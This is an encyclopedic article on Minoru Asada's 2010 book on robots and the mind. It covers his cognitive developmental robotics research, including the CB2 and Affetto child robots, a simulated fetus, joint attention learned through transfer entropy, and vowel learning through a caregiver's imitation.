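# Minoru Asada's ロボットという思想 (The Robot as Thought, 2010)

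## The book, its author and the research behind it

*ロボットという思想* (roughly "The Robot as Thought") is a 2010 book by Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University. Its subtitle, 脳と知能の謎に挑む, means "Taking On the Riddles of Brain and Intelligence". NHK Publishing issued it as number 1158 in NHK Books, a Japanese series for general readers. In much of his research at the time, Asada built robots that pick up abilities as infants do, and throughout his writing about this work he asked what building a robot reveals about people.

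JST, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, paid for much of that research. JST's *発表論文一覧*, the publication list of the project Asada directed, includes the book among its entries for 2010, alongside papers on infants' vowels, fetal movement and the beginnings of walking, so the agency evidently counted it as part of the project's output. The entry gives only bibliographic details.

The firmest evidence of the book's contents is a citation by Asada himself. In *ロボットを通じて考えるこころの未来* ("The Future of the Mind, Considered through Robots"), a 2010 article for a Kyoto University journal, Asada spells the Japanese word for "mind" in three ways, depending on whether he means a human adult's mind, an infant's or animal's, or a machine's. He cites the book for this practice but does not list its chapters or summarise its argument. His articles, talks and project records are the evidence for the rest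 of his thinking around 2010. They are a fair guide to the book, which came out in the middle of the same work, but they cannot show which of the arguments in them he included, or in what form.

### From robot football to infants

Born in 1953, Asada trained in control engineering, which aims to make machines behave as intended while conditions around them change. He took all three of his degrees at Osaka University, completing his doctorate in 1982, and made his career there apart from a period as a visiting researcher at the University of Maryland. *Asada Minoru*, his Osaka University staff record, dates his full professorship to 1995 and his chair in the graduate school of engineering to 1997. It also lists a 2001 award from Japan's science minister for bringing science to the public, so he had some standing as a populariser well before he wrote for NHK Books. He wrote his other book of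 the period, *ロボットインテリジェンス* ("Robot Intelligence", Iwanami, 2006), with the Tokyo roboticist Yasuo Kuniyoshi. In the 2010 article he refers readers to that book, not the NHK one, for a full discussion of how development proceeds.

Many roboticists outside Japan first knew Asada through RoboCup, the international competition in which teams of robots play football. He was president of RoboCup from 2002 to 2008, and Ferrein and Steinbauer interviewed him as a co-founder for *Looking Back on 20 Years of RoboCup* (2016). In *人工共感* ("Artificial Empathy", 2016), the slides of a seminar for economic policy researchers, Asada describes the idea behind the competition as settling on a standard problem so that everybody can advance research on intelligent robots by working on it together.

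The clearest account of what connects Asada's interests in robot football and infant development is a magazine article that JST published in April 2010, *ロボットを通じてヒトが見えてくる* ("Through Robots, People Come into View"), for which Okuda (奥田, 2010) interviewed Asada and a colleague. Okuda reasons that most robots imitate the movement of people or other animals, and that a humanoid robot's selling point in particular is how well it does so. Its designer therefore has to study how people move and, ultimately, how they come to move that way. Infants crawl, then pull themselves up on the furniture, then walk, but researchers could explain little of how this happens beyond saying that an infant's random movements, which they call body babbling, teach it how its muscles and limbs relate to each other. The Osaka group therefore planned to build a robot that, like a newborn, had learned nothing, watch how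 it came to move, and apply the findings to people.

In the interview, Asada gives the example of swaddling. In various parts of the world, parents bind an infant's arms and legs for long periods. When they free the limbs, the child walks normally, although it has never crawled. This is evidence against the view that crawling is a necessary step towards walking. Psychologists may not run a controlled experiment on children to test their theories about this, but they can run one on a robot as often as they like.

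M3-neony, the robot Okuda was reporting on, shows how directly one interest fed the other. Takashi Minato, a researcher on the project, told Okuda that it was basically the machine with which Team Osaka had won at RoboCup, with touch, sight and hearing added. It carried its own computer so that it could move about freely, and it had touch sensors all over its body, so a person could use a gentle touch to tell it to move a leg more or to stop. The group offered the robot to psychologists and others as a ready-made body, and did not advertise any new skill. Users could put in their own settings, replace the supplied learning program, and test their own hypotheses without being roboticists. Asada expected them to run into difficulties, and saw much of the value of the project in this. He said that people from different fields use a word like "environment" in quite different senses, and that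 sharing a machine makes them discover these differences.

Several of Asada's groups were then studying the transition from crawling to walking, partly with data from real infants, and he admitted that the infants were not behaving as hypothesized. He found this funny, and told Okuda that an experiment that only confirmed the hypothesis would have little point.

Okuda's article explains the thinking behind one robot and should not be read as the story of Asada's conversion to developmental research, which he had been doing for about ten years by 2010. In a recent survey of the field, JST dates the proposal of cognitive developmental robotics to around 2000 and names Asada among the Japanese researchers who played a large part from the outset. It identifies a workshop in April 2000 as the first meeting between roboticists interested in development and psychologists who studied it in people.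 Asada became president of RoboCup in 2002, and for most of the decade he worked on both robot football and infant development.

### What cognitive developmental robotics is

In Asada's definition, cognitive developmental robotics uses a constructive method to understand how human cognition develops. Researchers build an artificial system that acquires the ability they want to explain. In a 2011 guest lecture, summarised in Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014), he presented the field as both a way of understanding ourselves and a theory of how to design humanoids that live alongside people. Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other, since a robot might learn to walk well in a way no infant does, which would be a success for the designer but of little use to the psychologist.

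One of the two ideas at the core of Asada's programme is embodiment, the claim that having a body that acts in the world shapes intelligence and may even be necessary for it. His slides include a timetable of infancy that makes the claim concrete. At around five months infants gaze at their own hands, which Asada pairs with learning what hand movement a given muscle command produces and what command will bring the hand to a given place. At seven months they drop things and look to see where they fell, which he pairs with learning about cause and effect and the permanence of objects. A system with no hand could hardly learn about hand movement in this way, and it would have to learn about cause and effect and the permanence of objects without dropping things.

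The other idea is social interaction, which for an infant mostly means interaction with the caregiver, the adult whose responses guide what it learns. Parents do much of this without thinking. They read a feeling into the infant's face and then imitate or exaggerate the expression, so the infant sees on another face something that goes with its own state. On this basis, Asada divides development roughly into two parts. The earlier part takes place mainly within the individual, and the modeller has to work out the learning mechanism inside the infant or robot. In the later part, which takes place between individuals, the task is to design the surroundings, including other people. Asada therefore treats the caregiver as part of the environment, and anyone building a robot that develops has to consider who will look after it.

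### The ERATO Asada project

Most of the machines and models behind the book came out of a project usually called the Asada Synergistic Intelligence Project in English. Asada directed it from September 2005 to March 2011 under ERATO, a JST programme that funds large teams under a single research director. JST's *浅田共創知能システムプロジェクト*, the summary of the project's results, begins the case for the project with a criticism of neuroscience. New imaging methods had produced many measurements of the brain at work, but the research often only described what happens. It lacked an account of the inner mechanism as a system that changes over time, which made it hard to model how a brain deals with the outside world, including other people. JST's *ERATO 浅田共創知能システムプロジェクト事後評価報告書*, the evaluation at the project's end, notes that Japan led the world in humanoid robots and that the technology was advancing fast,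 but that nobody had properly worked out how to design a robot so that intelligence emerges from its interactions with its surroundings.

Four groups shared the work:

| Group | Leader | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Koh Hosoda (Osaka) | Robots with air-driven artificial muscles, arranged like a person's, for running and jumping |
| Interpersonal | Yasuo Kuniyoshi (Tokyo) | Computer simulation of the body and nervous system of a fetus and newborn |
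| Social | Hiroshi Ishiguro (Osaka) | The child robot CB2 and M3-neony |
| Mechanism | Toshio Inui (Kyoto) | Brain imaging and models of the brain processes involved |

By the end, according to JST, the teams had modelled several processes of cognitive development and matched them with brain structures, and had built the functions of motor development up to the age of two into robots that researchers from other fields could use. The evaluators praised the work both at the mid-term hearing in February 2009 and at the end. The same four people sat on both panels: a professor of engineering from Tokyo, two research managers from Toshiba and Sony, and a child neurologist. They were a strong panel for judging robots, but none was a developmental psychologist, so their praise carries less weight on whether the robots had taught anyone something new about children.

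A later review, JST's *ERATO「浅田共創知能システム」プロジェクト追跡評価報告書*, calls the opening up of cognitive developmental robotics the project's greatest achievement. Taken literally, this is too generous, because the field already had its own conferences when the project began. JST's more recent survey says that the project led the field's growth within Japan, which fits the dates better. The review also reports that the project's researchers gave 112 invited talks at international conferences after it closed, and that some of its technologies and humanoid platforms had gone into practical use or on sale. Asada directed a successor, the Constructive Developmental Science project, from 2012 to 2017. The project's page, *Specially Promoted Research "Constructive Developmental Science"*, repeats the complaint that neuroscience explains the fine structure of the brain but neglects social life, and adds that psychology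 observes behaviour but has trouble getting at the mechanism inside.

### CB2 and Affetto

CB2, the project's best-known robot, was a child android that the social group had finished before the mid-term evaluation. Its makers wanted a life-size machine with which a person could have physical contact, as an adult does when lifting or steadying a child. In the project's final report, JST describes an experiment in which people helped CB2 get up from the floor. The researchers reduced the interaction between helper and robot to a few overall quantities that they could plot and use to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. They were therefore measuring the joint performance of helper and robot, of which the robot's own skill was only one part.

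The robot attracted attention abroad. In 2008 a video by Ishiguro, Asada and colleagues about their work with a "biomimetic child-robot" won a 1,000-dollar best-video award at a symposium on learning robots. The evaluators wrote in JST's mid-term report that, by the February 2009 hearing, a large research project using CB2 as its platform had started at the University of California, San Diego. They took this as a sign of the international standing of the project they were evaluating. It is unclear what became of the robot after 2011.

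By 2010 Asada saw a shortcoming in CB2 and the robots that followed it. He wrote that his project had lacked a realistic baby robot, one that people would feel like treating as they would a real infant. This mattered because, if the caregiver's behaviour is part of what makes an infant develop, a researcher has to study the caregiver as well, and will learn little from adults who treat the robot as equipment. The designers of M3-neony had met the same difficulty. Minato told Okuda that they had deliberately positioned the eyes and shaped the bulge of the forehead to make the robot cute, because someone playing the mother would not otherwise handle it with affection.

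Hisashi Ishihara, Yuichiro Yoshikawa and Asada presented Affetto, a lifelike child robot with facial expressions, at the Robotics Society of Japan's 2010 conference. It was intended for research on development through attachment, the emotional bond between a child and their caregiver. The robot was still under construction when the Kyoto article appeared. Asada planned to use robots of this kind to analyse what caregivers do, and then to refine the models of development accordingly.

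Affetto lasted much longer than the project. Asada and his colleagues were still publishing on it in 2018, but judging by the papers' titles in Osaka University's record, they were using it for rather different purposes. One paper identifies and evaluates the mechanics of its face, as a basis for designing how the surface should move. Two others, written with colleagues from outside Osaka, use its air-driven body to test methods for storing a robot's motor skills and transferring them to new tasks. Engineers may well have to work out how to make a convincing face and a capable body before a robot can stand in for a child, but these questions are some way from the study of attachment for which Asada and his colleagues first built Affetto.

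## Can building a mind explain one?

Asada's answer depends on what he means by a mind. He spells *kokoro*, the Japanese word for "mind", in three scripts to distinguish three meanings, a usage he calls personal and deliberate and for which he cites *ロボットという思想*. The Chinese character 心 stands for the normal mind of a human adult. こころ, in the rounded hiragana script, stands for a mind that is still immature, or for what seems like a mind in animals. ココロ, in katakana, is for artefacts. Asada first explains it as an imitation of 心, then says that an imitation of こころ may be more accurate. He adds that katakana's square shape suits this use.

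Asada wants to investigate how a baby's こころ arises by trying to create a ココロ. He is not trying to copy an adult. For this to work, the こころ and the ココロ need to share only the mechanism he wants to explain. An anatomist can learn something about the heart from a pump, although the pump is not alive. Similarly, a robot that comes to follow a person's gaze might show how infants learn to do so, whether or not the robot is aware of anything.

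Asada's spelling leaves open whether a ココロ is a mind. もどき, his word for an imitation, suggests that it is not. But he also writes of a possible bridge from ココロ to こころ, which could mean only that findings about robots carry over to infants, or that a machine might one day have a こころ. Later, in *Artificial Pain*, he goes further and offers the working hypothesis that a nervous system for pain is a key component in shaping robots' conscious minds. A reader can reject this hypothesis and still accept the claim he made in 2010.

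Other writers used the word 心 less carefully. In the JST magazine, Okuda described M3-neony as 心のない肉体, "a body without a mind", and wrote that the researcher could decide what kind of 心 to give it. In Asada's usage, a researcher could give it at most a ココロ.

### From hypothesis to robot and back

According to JST's *Cognitive Developmental Robotics Approach*, an English account of the programme, engineers who want to give machines higher human abilities have only a shallow understanding of those abilities. The case for building starts from this problem, since a robot programmed directly with an ability can only reflect what the engineers already believed about it, but if the robot has to acquire the ability, they may find out that they were wrong.

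In the Kyoto article, Asada describes how researchers turn findings from neuroscience and psychology into a computational model, which forces them to state exactly what they think the infant does. They use computer simulation for anything they cannot build, most obviously growth, since a robot's body stays the same size. They then test the model in real robots, animals or people and revise the hypothesis.

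At the same time, the researchers develop new ways of studying people. They image the brain, run experiments on humans and animals, and design new measuring devices. They can also use a robot as an experimental subject that behaves the same way every time. Measurements may lead them to a new model, which they may then use to decide what to measure next.

Asada's remarks on joint attention suggest how this could work. In the simulations he describes, the learner learns to align its gaze with its caregiver's by discovering that the caregiver's responses depend on its actions. The caregiver's responsiveness affects which behaviours appear. Psychologists could look for this effect in real families, and its absence would be evidence against the model.

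*ロボティクスと社会* ("Robotics and Society"; JST, 2021), an unsigned chapter that draws heavily on Asada's publications, traces the method to the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico. Vico disagreed with Descartes and held that people verify a truth by creating or inventing something rather than by observing. The chapter traces the idea of embodiment to Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who pointed out that the body that sees and touches is also a body that others can see and touch. The body therefore connects the physical world with a person's experience of it.

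Vico's principle suits a clock better than a robot that learns. A clock's designer knows why the hands move, but someone who designs a learning rule and lets it run may have to investigate the skill that results, much as developers of language models have to investigate their models. The Osaka models of 2010 were small enough to take apart, which helps a great deal, but the understanding then comes from taking the model apart and altering it after it is built.

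Natsuhiko Yoshida, one of the first Japanese philosophers to write at length about robots, passed over this difficulty. In *ロボットの哲学* ("The Philosophy of Robots", 1971), he reasoned that if anyone completed a robot with a mind, science would have fully understood the human mind, and he worried about what would then become of religion and beauty. This account of Yoshida comes from Okamoto's (岡本慎平, 2013) survey *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan"). In one line of a footnote, Okamoto also cites Asada's book as pointing in a similar direction to a colleague's proposal to apply the constructive approach to ethics, which places it among works that use robots to understand people.

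### The paradigm shift

In the Kyoto article, Asada observes that neuroscientists and psychologists describe development at such different levels that their results do not fit together. He writes that cognitive developmental robotics aims not only to fill this gap but also to create a new field. For this he cites his own five-page article from earlier that year, *Is Paradigm Shift Possible by Cognitive Developmental Robotics?* (2010), in the Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan.

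Asada put the question to English readers in a 2011 book chapter, *Can cognitive developmental robotics cause a paradigm shift?* He starts with brain imaging, which had moved from static pictures of small areas to showing the activity of the whole brain over time. Scientists usually regard such technology as a supporting tool for biology. Asada asks whether technology could instead be a means of inventing new science, and offers the synthetic, or constructive, approach as a candidate.

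Asada names one condition that seems necessary, that the work be transdisciplinary. As JST's 2021 chapter explains the term, roboticists and psychologists have to form a new discipline with its own standards, in which designing something that works counts as a way of explaining it. Working side by side, or even overlapping, is not enough. Asada also thinks it essential to learn how to represent and design "subjectivity". This is the most ambitious part of the proposal and the furthest from anything the robots of 2010 could do.

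The question mark in both titles was justified. JST's 2023 survey of the field describes its principles as still partial and fragmentary, finds hardly any work of this kind in the United States or China, and suggests that the field may need another flagship project like Asada's. Psychologists and neuroscientists had not reorganised their work around robots. That year Asada published *Creation of Future Robotics by Revisiting Cognitive Developmental Robotics* (2023) in the same journal. Judging by the title, he now presented the programme as a resource for making the next generation of robots and no longer asked about a change of paradigm. CiNet, a Japanese brain research centre, still lists physical embodiment and social interaction as the core ideas in its profile of him, *Minoru Asada*.

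### Does the robot do it as a child does?

A robot may do what a child does through a quite different mechanism. There are many ways to make a machine follow someone's gaze, and a successful demonstration shows only that one of them works. Asada came close to conceding this in 2010, when he ended the Kyoto article by admitting that each study had reproduced only one function, that the requirements for a mind remained "somewhat vague", and that he had not yet dealt with the basic problem of emotion.

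One reply is that a physical robot rules out many models that would work on a computer. A program may succeed because its author gave it tidy inputs, whereas a robot has to cope with its own sensors and weight and the people around it. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019), a review, applies this argument to words. Putting a model in a robot lets researchers test whether its symbols connect with things in the world, and the review describes this as a strong constraint on which models are plausible.

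Researchers can also compare the inner workings of a model with those of a brain. Asada reports that his group modelled how infants learn where things are in relation to their heads, and that the model developed artificial neurons that behaved like cells recorded in monkeys' brains. This is better evidence than a match in behaviour, although two systems that match in one respect can still differ in the rest.

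Yukie Nagai, then also at Osaka, tried to explain many abilities with one principle. In *認知発達の原理を探る* ("Exploring the Principle of Cognitive Development", 2016), Nagai argues that infants acquire these abilities by learning to predict what they will sense and how their movements will change it, and that the same theory can help explain how autism arises. A theory that covers many abilities, as well as cases where development takes a different course, has passed a harder test than one fitted to a single skill.

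Most of the field has not worked like this. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) quotes the field's textbook, in which Angelo Cangelosi and Matthew Schlesinger acknowledge that most studies specialise in one cognitive faculty. They attribute this to the youth of the discipline and the complexity of working with bodies. According to JST's survey, researchers have also modelled separate stages of development, each with a task that belongs to that age, and have hardly begun to model the transitions between them. This considerably weakens the reply about physical robots, because a laboratory that builds a new model for each skill can choose whatever mechanism is convenient, while an infant has to do everything with one brain.

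For now, Asada's method is better at showing that an explanation could be right than that it is right. That is still useful when somebody claims there is no alternative. Psychologists disagree, for example, about whether newborns' apparent ability to imitate faces is innate. Asada points out that fetuses touch their own faces from about the fourteenth or fifteenth week. If a model could learn the layout of a face by touch and then match it with faces it saw, that would show the ability need not be innate. It might still be innate, and only work with infants could settle that.

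### Is a mind something that others grant?

Some Japanese philosophers would say that Asada is looking for the mind in the wrong place. Shōzō Ōmori treated robot minds as part of the old problem of how anyone can know that other people have minds. In *流れとよどみ* (1981), as Okamoto recounts, Ōmori proposed to ask instead whether people can behave towards a robot as they do towards a being with a soul, that is, whether human animism can extend to robots. Masao Kurosaki took a similar view in *哲学者はアンドロイドの夢を見たか* ("Did the Philosopher Dream of Androids?", 1987). He held that intelligence comes about in a person's or computer's dealings with others, rather than being a property inside them. If so, work on a robot's learning mechanism will never be enough to explain intelligence.

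Asada could accept much of this, since in his account too a baby develops partly because caregivers read feelings into its face. The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi describes a similar exchange in an article for アド・スタディーズ (2023), a journal about advertising. A baby reaches towards a dummy and makes a noise, and the parent takes this as a request and hands the dummy over. The gesture works as communication because the parent interprets it. Taniguchi thinks the meaning of written language also lies in the reader's interpretation, not in the string of characters.

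Kurosaki thinks intelligence consists in the relationship, while Asada treats the relationship as one of its causes. They would probably disagree about a robot that everybody loved but that learned nothing. By Ōmori's criterion it might well count as intelligent, but Asada would have to count it as a failure. Asada's view is the stronger one, at least for his own purpose, because a theory of development has to explain why the same affectionate parent gets such different results from a baby and a doll.

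Masahiko Igashira (井頭昌彦) made the relational view more precise in 2012 by considering how to design a robot that feels pain. He starts from the idea that people understand a word through its use, so the designer has to make the robot behave so that "the robot is in pain" becomes an appropriate thing to say. Igashira saw that people might still suspect the robot only seems to be in pain. He answers that intuitions can change. If people came to give such robots moral consideration, they would naturally come to treat them as having minds, so the designer should also build in behaviour that arouses moral concern.

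People's intuitions about robots change easily. According to *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, earlier research had found that people are more inclined to ascribe a mind to a robot when they see somebody harm it on purpose. In 2015, many people expressed sympathy on social media for hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that somebody had beheaded in Philadelphia, but the attack can hardly have given it the ability to suffer. If intuitions change when a robot's inner workings have not improved, a change of intuition is poor evidence that there is no cheat.

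Following Asada's method, we might look at how the behaviour arose. If a designer scripted the robot's cries, the suspicion is justified. If the robot developed them from damage to its body and the responses of people around it, at least some of what causes them resembles what causes a child's cries. This does not prove that the robot feels anything, and with the three spellings Asada can leave that question open.

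### Does intelligence need a body?

JST's account of the programme uses Kuniyoshi's definition of embodiment, in which the body limits how an agent and its surroundings can interact, gives those interactions a meaningful structure, and is the physical basis on which cognition and action form. The body's shape and material can also make some behaviours much easier to learn, according to the 2019 review of language models in robots.

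None of this shows that intelligence needs a body, and large language models are strong evidence that it does not. They learn mostly from text, have no childhood, and can reason, write and carry out complicated tasks. Before their rise, in a 2019 paper for a symposium on the philosophy of AI and robots, Asada pointed out the limits of deep learning, the technique behind these models, "from a viewpoint of the emergence of consciousness". A very capable model could fail by that standard, so the models' success does not refute him. However, his criticism concerns consciousness and does not show that intelligence needs a body.

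Kuniyoshi (國吉, 2024) is blunter about language models. In *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* ("Towards Next-Generation AI That Truly Benefits People"), he states that GPT does not really understand meaning and that training it on human feedback gives only shallow control over its output. He proposes to develop intelligence and a sense of morality from the body instead. But the more a model can do with language, the harder it becomes to say what a real understanding of meaning would add.

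JST's survey describes cognitive developmental robotics as modelling a child's process of learning, and foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models, as modelling the result of an adult's learning. JST acknowledged in 2023 that these networks seemed much better than earlier ones at abstraction and something like reasoning, and recommended studying them from a developmental point of view. Even a perfect model of the adult would leave it unclear how the child got there, since no infant starts by learning from a vast library of text. Language models are therefore little threat to Asada's attempt to explain development, but a much greater threat to his other aim, a theory of how to design robots, because they offer engineers a way to build robots without modelling infancy.

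Researchers are still interested in bodies. Neuroscientists at two Californian universities and a researcher at Google DeepMind took up the question in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025). Engineers have been trying to add the body last. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes an agent that acts in a 3D simulation of a simplified household, with a language model as its central reasoning engine. One attraction of this design is that older ones needed many separate components for different aspects of cognition. The difficulty is turning general verbal reasoning into particular movements. Instructions are ambiguous, and an agent may try to handle the wrong object.

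The agent receives its observations mainly as descriptions in words, which give the type and position of each object. An infant has to discover that objects exist and where they are in relation to its hands. Asada's robots were meant to investigate these problems, but somebody has already solved them before the language model starts work. This matters more than the use of a simulated house, which is no objection in itself because Asada's own method allows for simulated bodies.

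Robots that learn from physical data face some of those problems directly. In *A Consideration of Robot Foundation Models as Embodied Intelligence*, Ogata (2026), who directs a robotics institute at Waseda University, reports that robots can now learn to control their whole bodies by trial and error in simulation, with much more polished results than before. Robots usually learn to handle objects by imitating examples. Ogata notes that this work progressed rapidly in 2024, but engineers still have to collect thousands of examples for each task. A foundation model may reduce that number by carrying over what it has learned from other tasks. Even then, an engineer might want to know why a small child, who also practises a great deal, can learn to pick up a cup without thousands of demonstrations.

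## How a mind might grow from a body and a caregiver

In the 2010 Kyoto article, Asada maps development from reflexes through sensorimotor coordination, perception and voluntary movement to higher cognition. The sequence follows the layers of the nervous system, from the spinal cord and brainstem to the neocortex. These layers reflect evolution, and Asada suggests, as "a very rough proposal", that they also fit the order in which an individual develops. The early part of the map mostly concerns a single body and the later part mostly concerns interactions between people, though he sees no break between the two.

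Asada arranges his project's studies, most of them from the 2000s, around the map. It is unconfirmed whether he discusses any particular one in *ロボットという思想*, but he had their results available when he wrote it.

### A simulated fetus

Infants show some cognitive abilities at birth, before they have experienced the outside world. JST's project page *Developmental simulation of a musculoskeletal and nervous system* describes this as the puzzle that led the Tokyo group to simulate a baby, beginning in the womb. The group wanted to know whether a body could organise its own movements, and form a map of itself in the brain, without anyone programming the coordination.

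Kuniyoshi and Sangawa (2006), in *Early motor development from partially ordered neural-body dynamics*, modelled a skeleton, muscles, and the sense organs in muscles and tendons, connected to spinal circuits, rhythm generators in the brainstem and a simple cortex. The rhythm generators are chaotic, so their output never quite repeats. They influence one another through the body: when one muscle pulls on a limb, it stretches others, and the sensors in those muscles send signals that alter the rhythms driving those muscles. The resulting movement is irregular for a while, settles into a regular pattern, then becomes irregular again.

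A robot that Kuniyoshi (2019), in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development*, describes shows the principle in a simpler form. It has twelve legs, and a copy of one small function drives each of them:

f(x) = 1 − αx²

Here x is the reading from the leg's own sensor and f(x) sets the force on that leg. The number α controls how irregularly the function behaves. If each output becomes the next input, the function is chaotic for values of α between about 1.4 and 2. The robot had no preset gait, reward or training, yet it settled into regular locomotion within a few seconds. When it hit a wall, the pattern broke up, and after about two and a half seconds a new one formed and moved the robot in another direction.

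The fetus model adds learning. Its first version had a body of spheres and cylinders with 198 muscles. At the start, everything in the sensorimotor part of the brain model connects to everything else. Hebbian learning then strengthens the connections between units that are active at the same time, and a self-organising map brings units that respond to similar signals close together. A kicking leg excites many of the leg's sensors at once, so the units that respond to the leg end up close together. The simulated cortex thus formed a map of the body, and the movements gradually became more orderly. With an infant's body, the model rolled over and made crawling-like motions.

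Kuniyoshi and Sangawa called those infant experiments preliminary, and a body with a baby's proportions might roll over for many reasons. The group's 2010 experiments are better evidence because they include a comparison. By then the models had more than 1,500 touch-sensitive points. Hiroki Mori and Kuniyoshi ran the fetus model once with these points distributed as on a human body and once with them spread evenly, and found that the human distribution led to human-like development. In a related study, dense touch sensors on the hands and face were enough to make the fetus model bring its hand to its face more often. The researchers had not programmed this habit, but they had supplied the anatomy, so the model replaces an inborn behaviour with an inborn arrangement of the skin.

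The Tokyo group has continued this work. Kuniyoshi describes a later simulated fetus, at 32 weeks of gestation, with 390 muscles, 3,000 touch receptors and a cortex of 2.6 million neurons, floating in simulated amniotic fluid. The researchers compared what the cortex learned inside and outside the womb. Kanazawa (2025) reports in a slide presentation that the change of surroundings altered the neural responses. He warns against equating this with premature birth, though it may be relevant to shortened gestation. Research on real babies also offers some support. The University of Tokyo (2022) announced that an analysis of infants' spontaneous movements, using a computer model of the muscles, implied that infants explore a variety of actions rather than simply repeating one until they have learned it.

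### Finding a face by touch

An infant cannot see its own face, so to copy someone who sticks out their tongue, it has to know which part of its own body corresponds to the part it sees. Asada had been working on a more general form of this problem for years. An essay in Biohistory Journal (2002) explains it to lay readers by describing a robot that moves about, happens to touch something, and builds up a scheme of its body surface from what all its sensors register at that moment.

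Fuke, Ogino and Asada (2007), in *Invisible facial parts detection in the tactile body image*, applied the idea to the face. Their robot first watches its own hand while it moves its arm, and a neural network learns how a small change in the joint angles shifts the hand:

Δh ≈ J(θ) Δθ

Δθ is the change in the joint angles, Δh is the resulting change in the hand's position, and the Jacobian J(θ) converts the first into the second when the arm is in posture θ. Once the robot has learned J, it can estimate the hand's position without seeing it, by adding up the small shifts as the hand moves out of view. When the hand lands on a touch sensor in the face, the robot can use that estimate as the sensor's position.

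In the version Asada describes, the simulated face has 441 touch sensors in a 21-by-21 grid, and the robot starts with a random estimate of how they are arranged. As it touches its face, the estimate improves until the left eye, nose, right eye and mouth are in the right positions relative to each other. The robot identifies these features by the abrupt changes in its sensor signals as its hand moves over the face. It then matches them with conspicuous features it sees on other people's faces, and Asada offers this match as a basis for imitation.

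The robot in this model has to watch its hand before it can find its face, which makes the model awkward as an explanation of newborns, since a baby an hour old has had little chance to do so. Toshio Inui's group in Kyoto, also part of the project, built a model without this requirement. JST's *Imagery and Mental Simulation* explains that it relies on "double touch", the paired signals from the hand and the face when one touches the other. One pathway registers where on the face the touch falls, another registers the shape, and Hebbian connections join the two. Inui's model formed something like a visual image of a face without any visual input, which a fetus could in principle do too.

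### Following a gaze

Joint attention, in which two individuals look at the same object, belongs to the social part of Asada's map. It is hard to explain how an infant, surrounded by sights and sounds, discovers that the direction of someone's gaze is useful.

Sumioka, Yoshikawa and Asada (2008), in *Learning of Joint Attention from Detecting Causality Based on Transfer Entropy*, had their learner look for causes. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much one changing quantity, X, helps to predict another, Y:

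T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ, xₜ) · log₂( p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ) )

The small t marks the present moment and t+1 the next one. The bottom of the fraction, p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ), is the probability of Y's next value given only its present one. The top is the same probability when X is also known. If knowing X doesn't help predict Y, the two are equal, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Each logarithm is multiplied by the probability of that combination of values, so common combinations count for more, and Σ adds the results. With a logarithm to base 2, the answer is in bits.

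Suppose, as an invented example, that a caregiver looks left or right equally often, always at a toy, while the infant turns left or right at random. The infant sees the toy half the time. Knowing only which way the infant turned, or only where the caregiver looked, does not help predict whether the infant will see the toy, so each has a transfer entropy of 0 bits. Knowing both makes the outcome certain, and the transfer entropy is 1 bit. A learner that examined each factor separately would miss the connection. Sumioka and colleagues therefore designed their measure to detect effects of the robot's own action that depend on particular conditions, such as what the other person is doing.

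The simulated learner came to align its gaze with its caregiver's in this way. In a follow-up, *Reproducing Interaction Contingency Toward Open-Ended Development of Social Actions* (2010), Sumioka, Yoshikawa and Asada let the robot search all possible pairs of variables for ones worth connecting. The robot began to use each connection it found, which changed how the caregiver responded and exposed new connections. This process determined the order in which social actions appeared, so nobody had to program it.

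Real infants may not get the evidence this learner gets. Sun and Yoshida (2022) point to recordings showing that infants rarely look at a parent's face while the two interact, and suggest that infants learn gaze following from several kinds of cue together. This is a serious problem for a model in which the face is the only cue, but less so for the general method, which could also find useful connections with the parent's hands or voice if the designer had included them among the variables.

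### Why peekaboo becomes fun

At around four months, infants become sensitive to regularities in their caregivers' behavior. In *Acquiring the early communication based on the reward prediction model*, Ooide, Watanabe and colleagues (2007) asked what a baby needs to enjoy peekaboo. Their answer draws on research on dopamine neurons, which are involved in predicting reward, and on how the hippocampus and the amygdala, which deal with memory and emotion, work together.

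The robot has an internal emotional state. A sudden change, such as a loud noise or the appearance of a face, raises that state and makes the robot store the sequence of events around it. The next time, the robot uses the stored sequence to predict what the caregiver will do. The researchers put the model into a virtual robot, and one of them played the caregiver. When the memory was not working, each reappearance of the face only raised the robot's arousal, a sort of surprise. When the memory was working, the robot could compare its prediction with what happened, and it entered a pleasant state.

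In the model, "pleasure" is a number that rises under conditions the designers chose, so its appearance is not much of a finding. The claim that babies should react differently to the same game depending on whether they can remember it is more useful. A psychologist could test this by varying the delay before the face reappears. An infant old enough to predict the game should mind an irregular delay more than a younger one, who is only being startled.

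### How a caregiver's mishearing could teach vowels

Infants begin to coo at two or three months, and they coo more when the caregiver imitates them. Before six months, they can tell apart the vowels of any language. After that, they increasingly hear sounds as members of their own language's categories. A sound near the centre of a category seems closer to the centre than it is, which researchers call the magnet effect.

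In *How infant-caregiver interactions affect the early development of vocalization*, Asada argues that infants cannot learn to speak by trying sounds until one matches what they heard, because their voices are acoustically too different from an adult's to produce a match.

In 2003 Yuichiro Yoshikawa, Asada and colleagues let the caregiver solve this problem. Their robot had an artificial voice source and a silicone vocal tract, which it squeezed into different shapes. When it made vowel-like sounds, the caregiver repeated them in her own voice. Hebbian learning connected a layer of units for what the robot heard to another for the shape of its tract. By choosing what to repeat, the caregiver had in effect decided which sounds were alike across the two voices, so the robot never had to. A later version also watched her lips, which made learning faster.

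In 2008, Hisashi Ishihara and colleagues simulated mutual imitation between an infant and a caregiver without assuming that the caregiver was a perfect listener. They gave her two biases. The magnet effect pulls what she hears towards the nearest of her own vowels. In "auto-mirroring", she expects the infant to be copying her, so she hears its sound as closer to what she has just said. The researchers plotted the sounds by their two lowest formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that largely distinguish one vowel from another. The infant's sounds were scattered at first, but when the two biases were suitably balanced, the sounds gathered into the pattern of her vowels.

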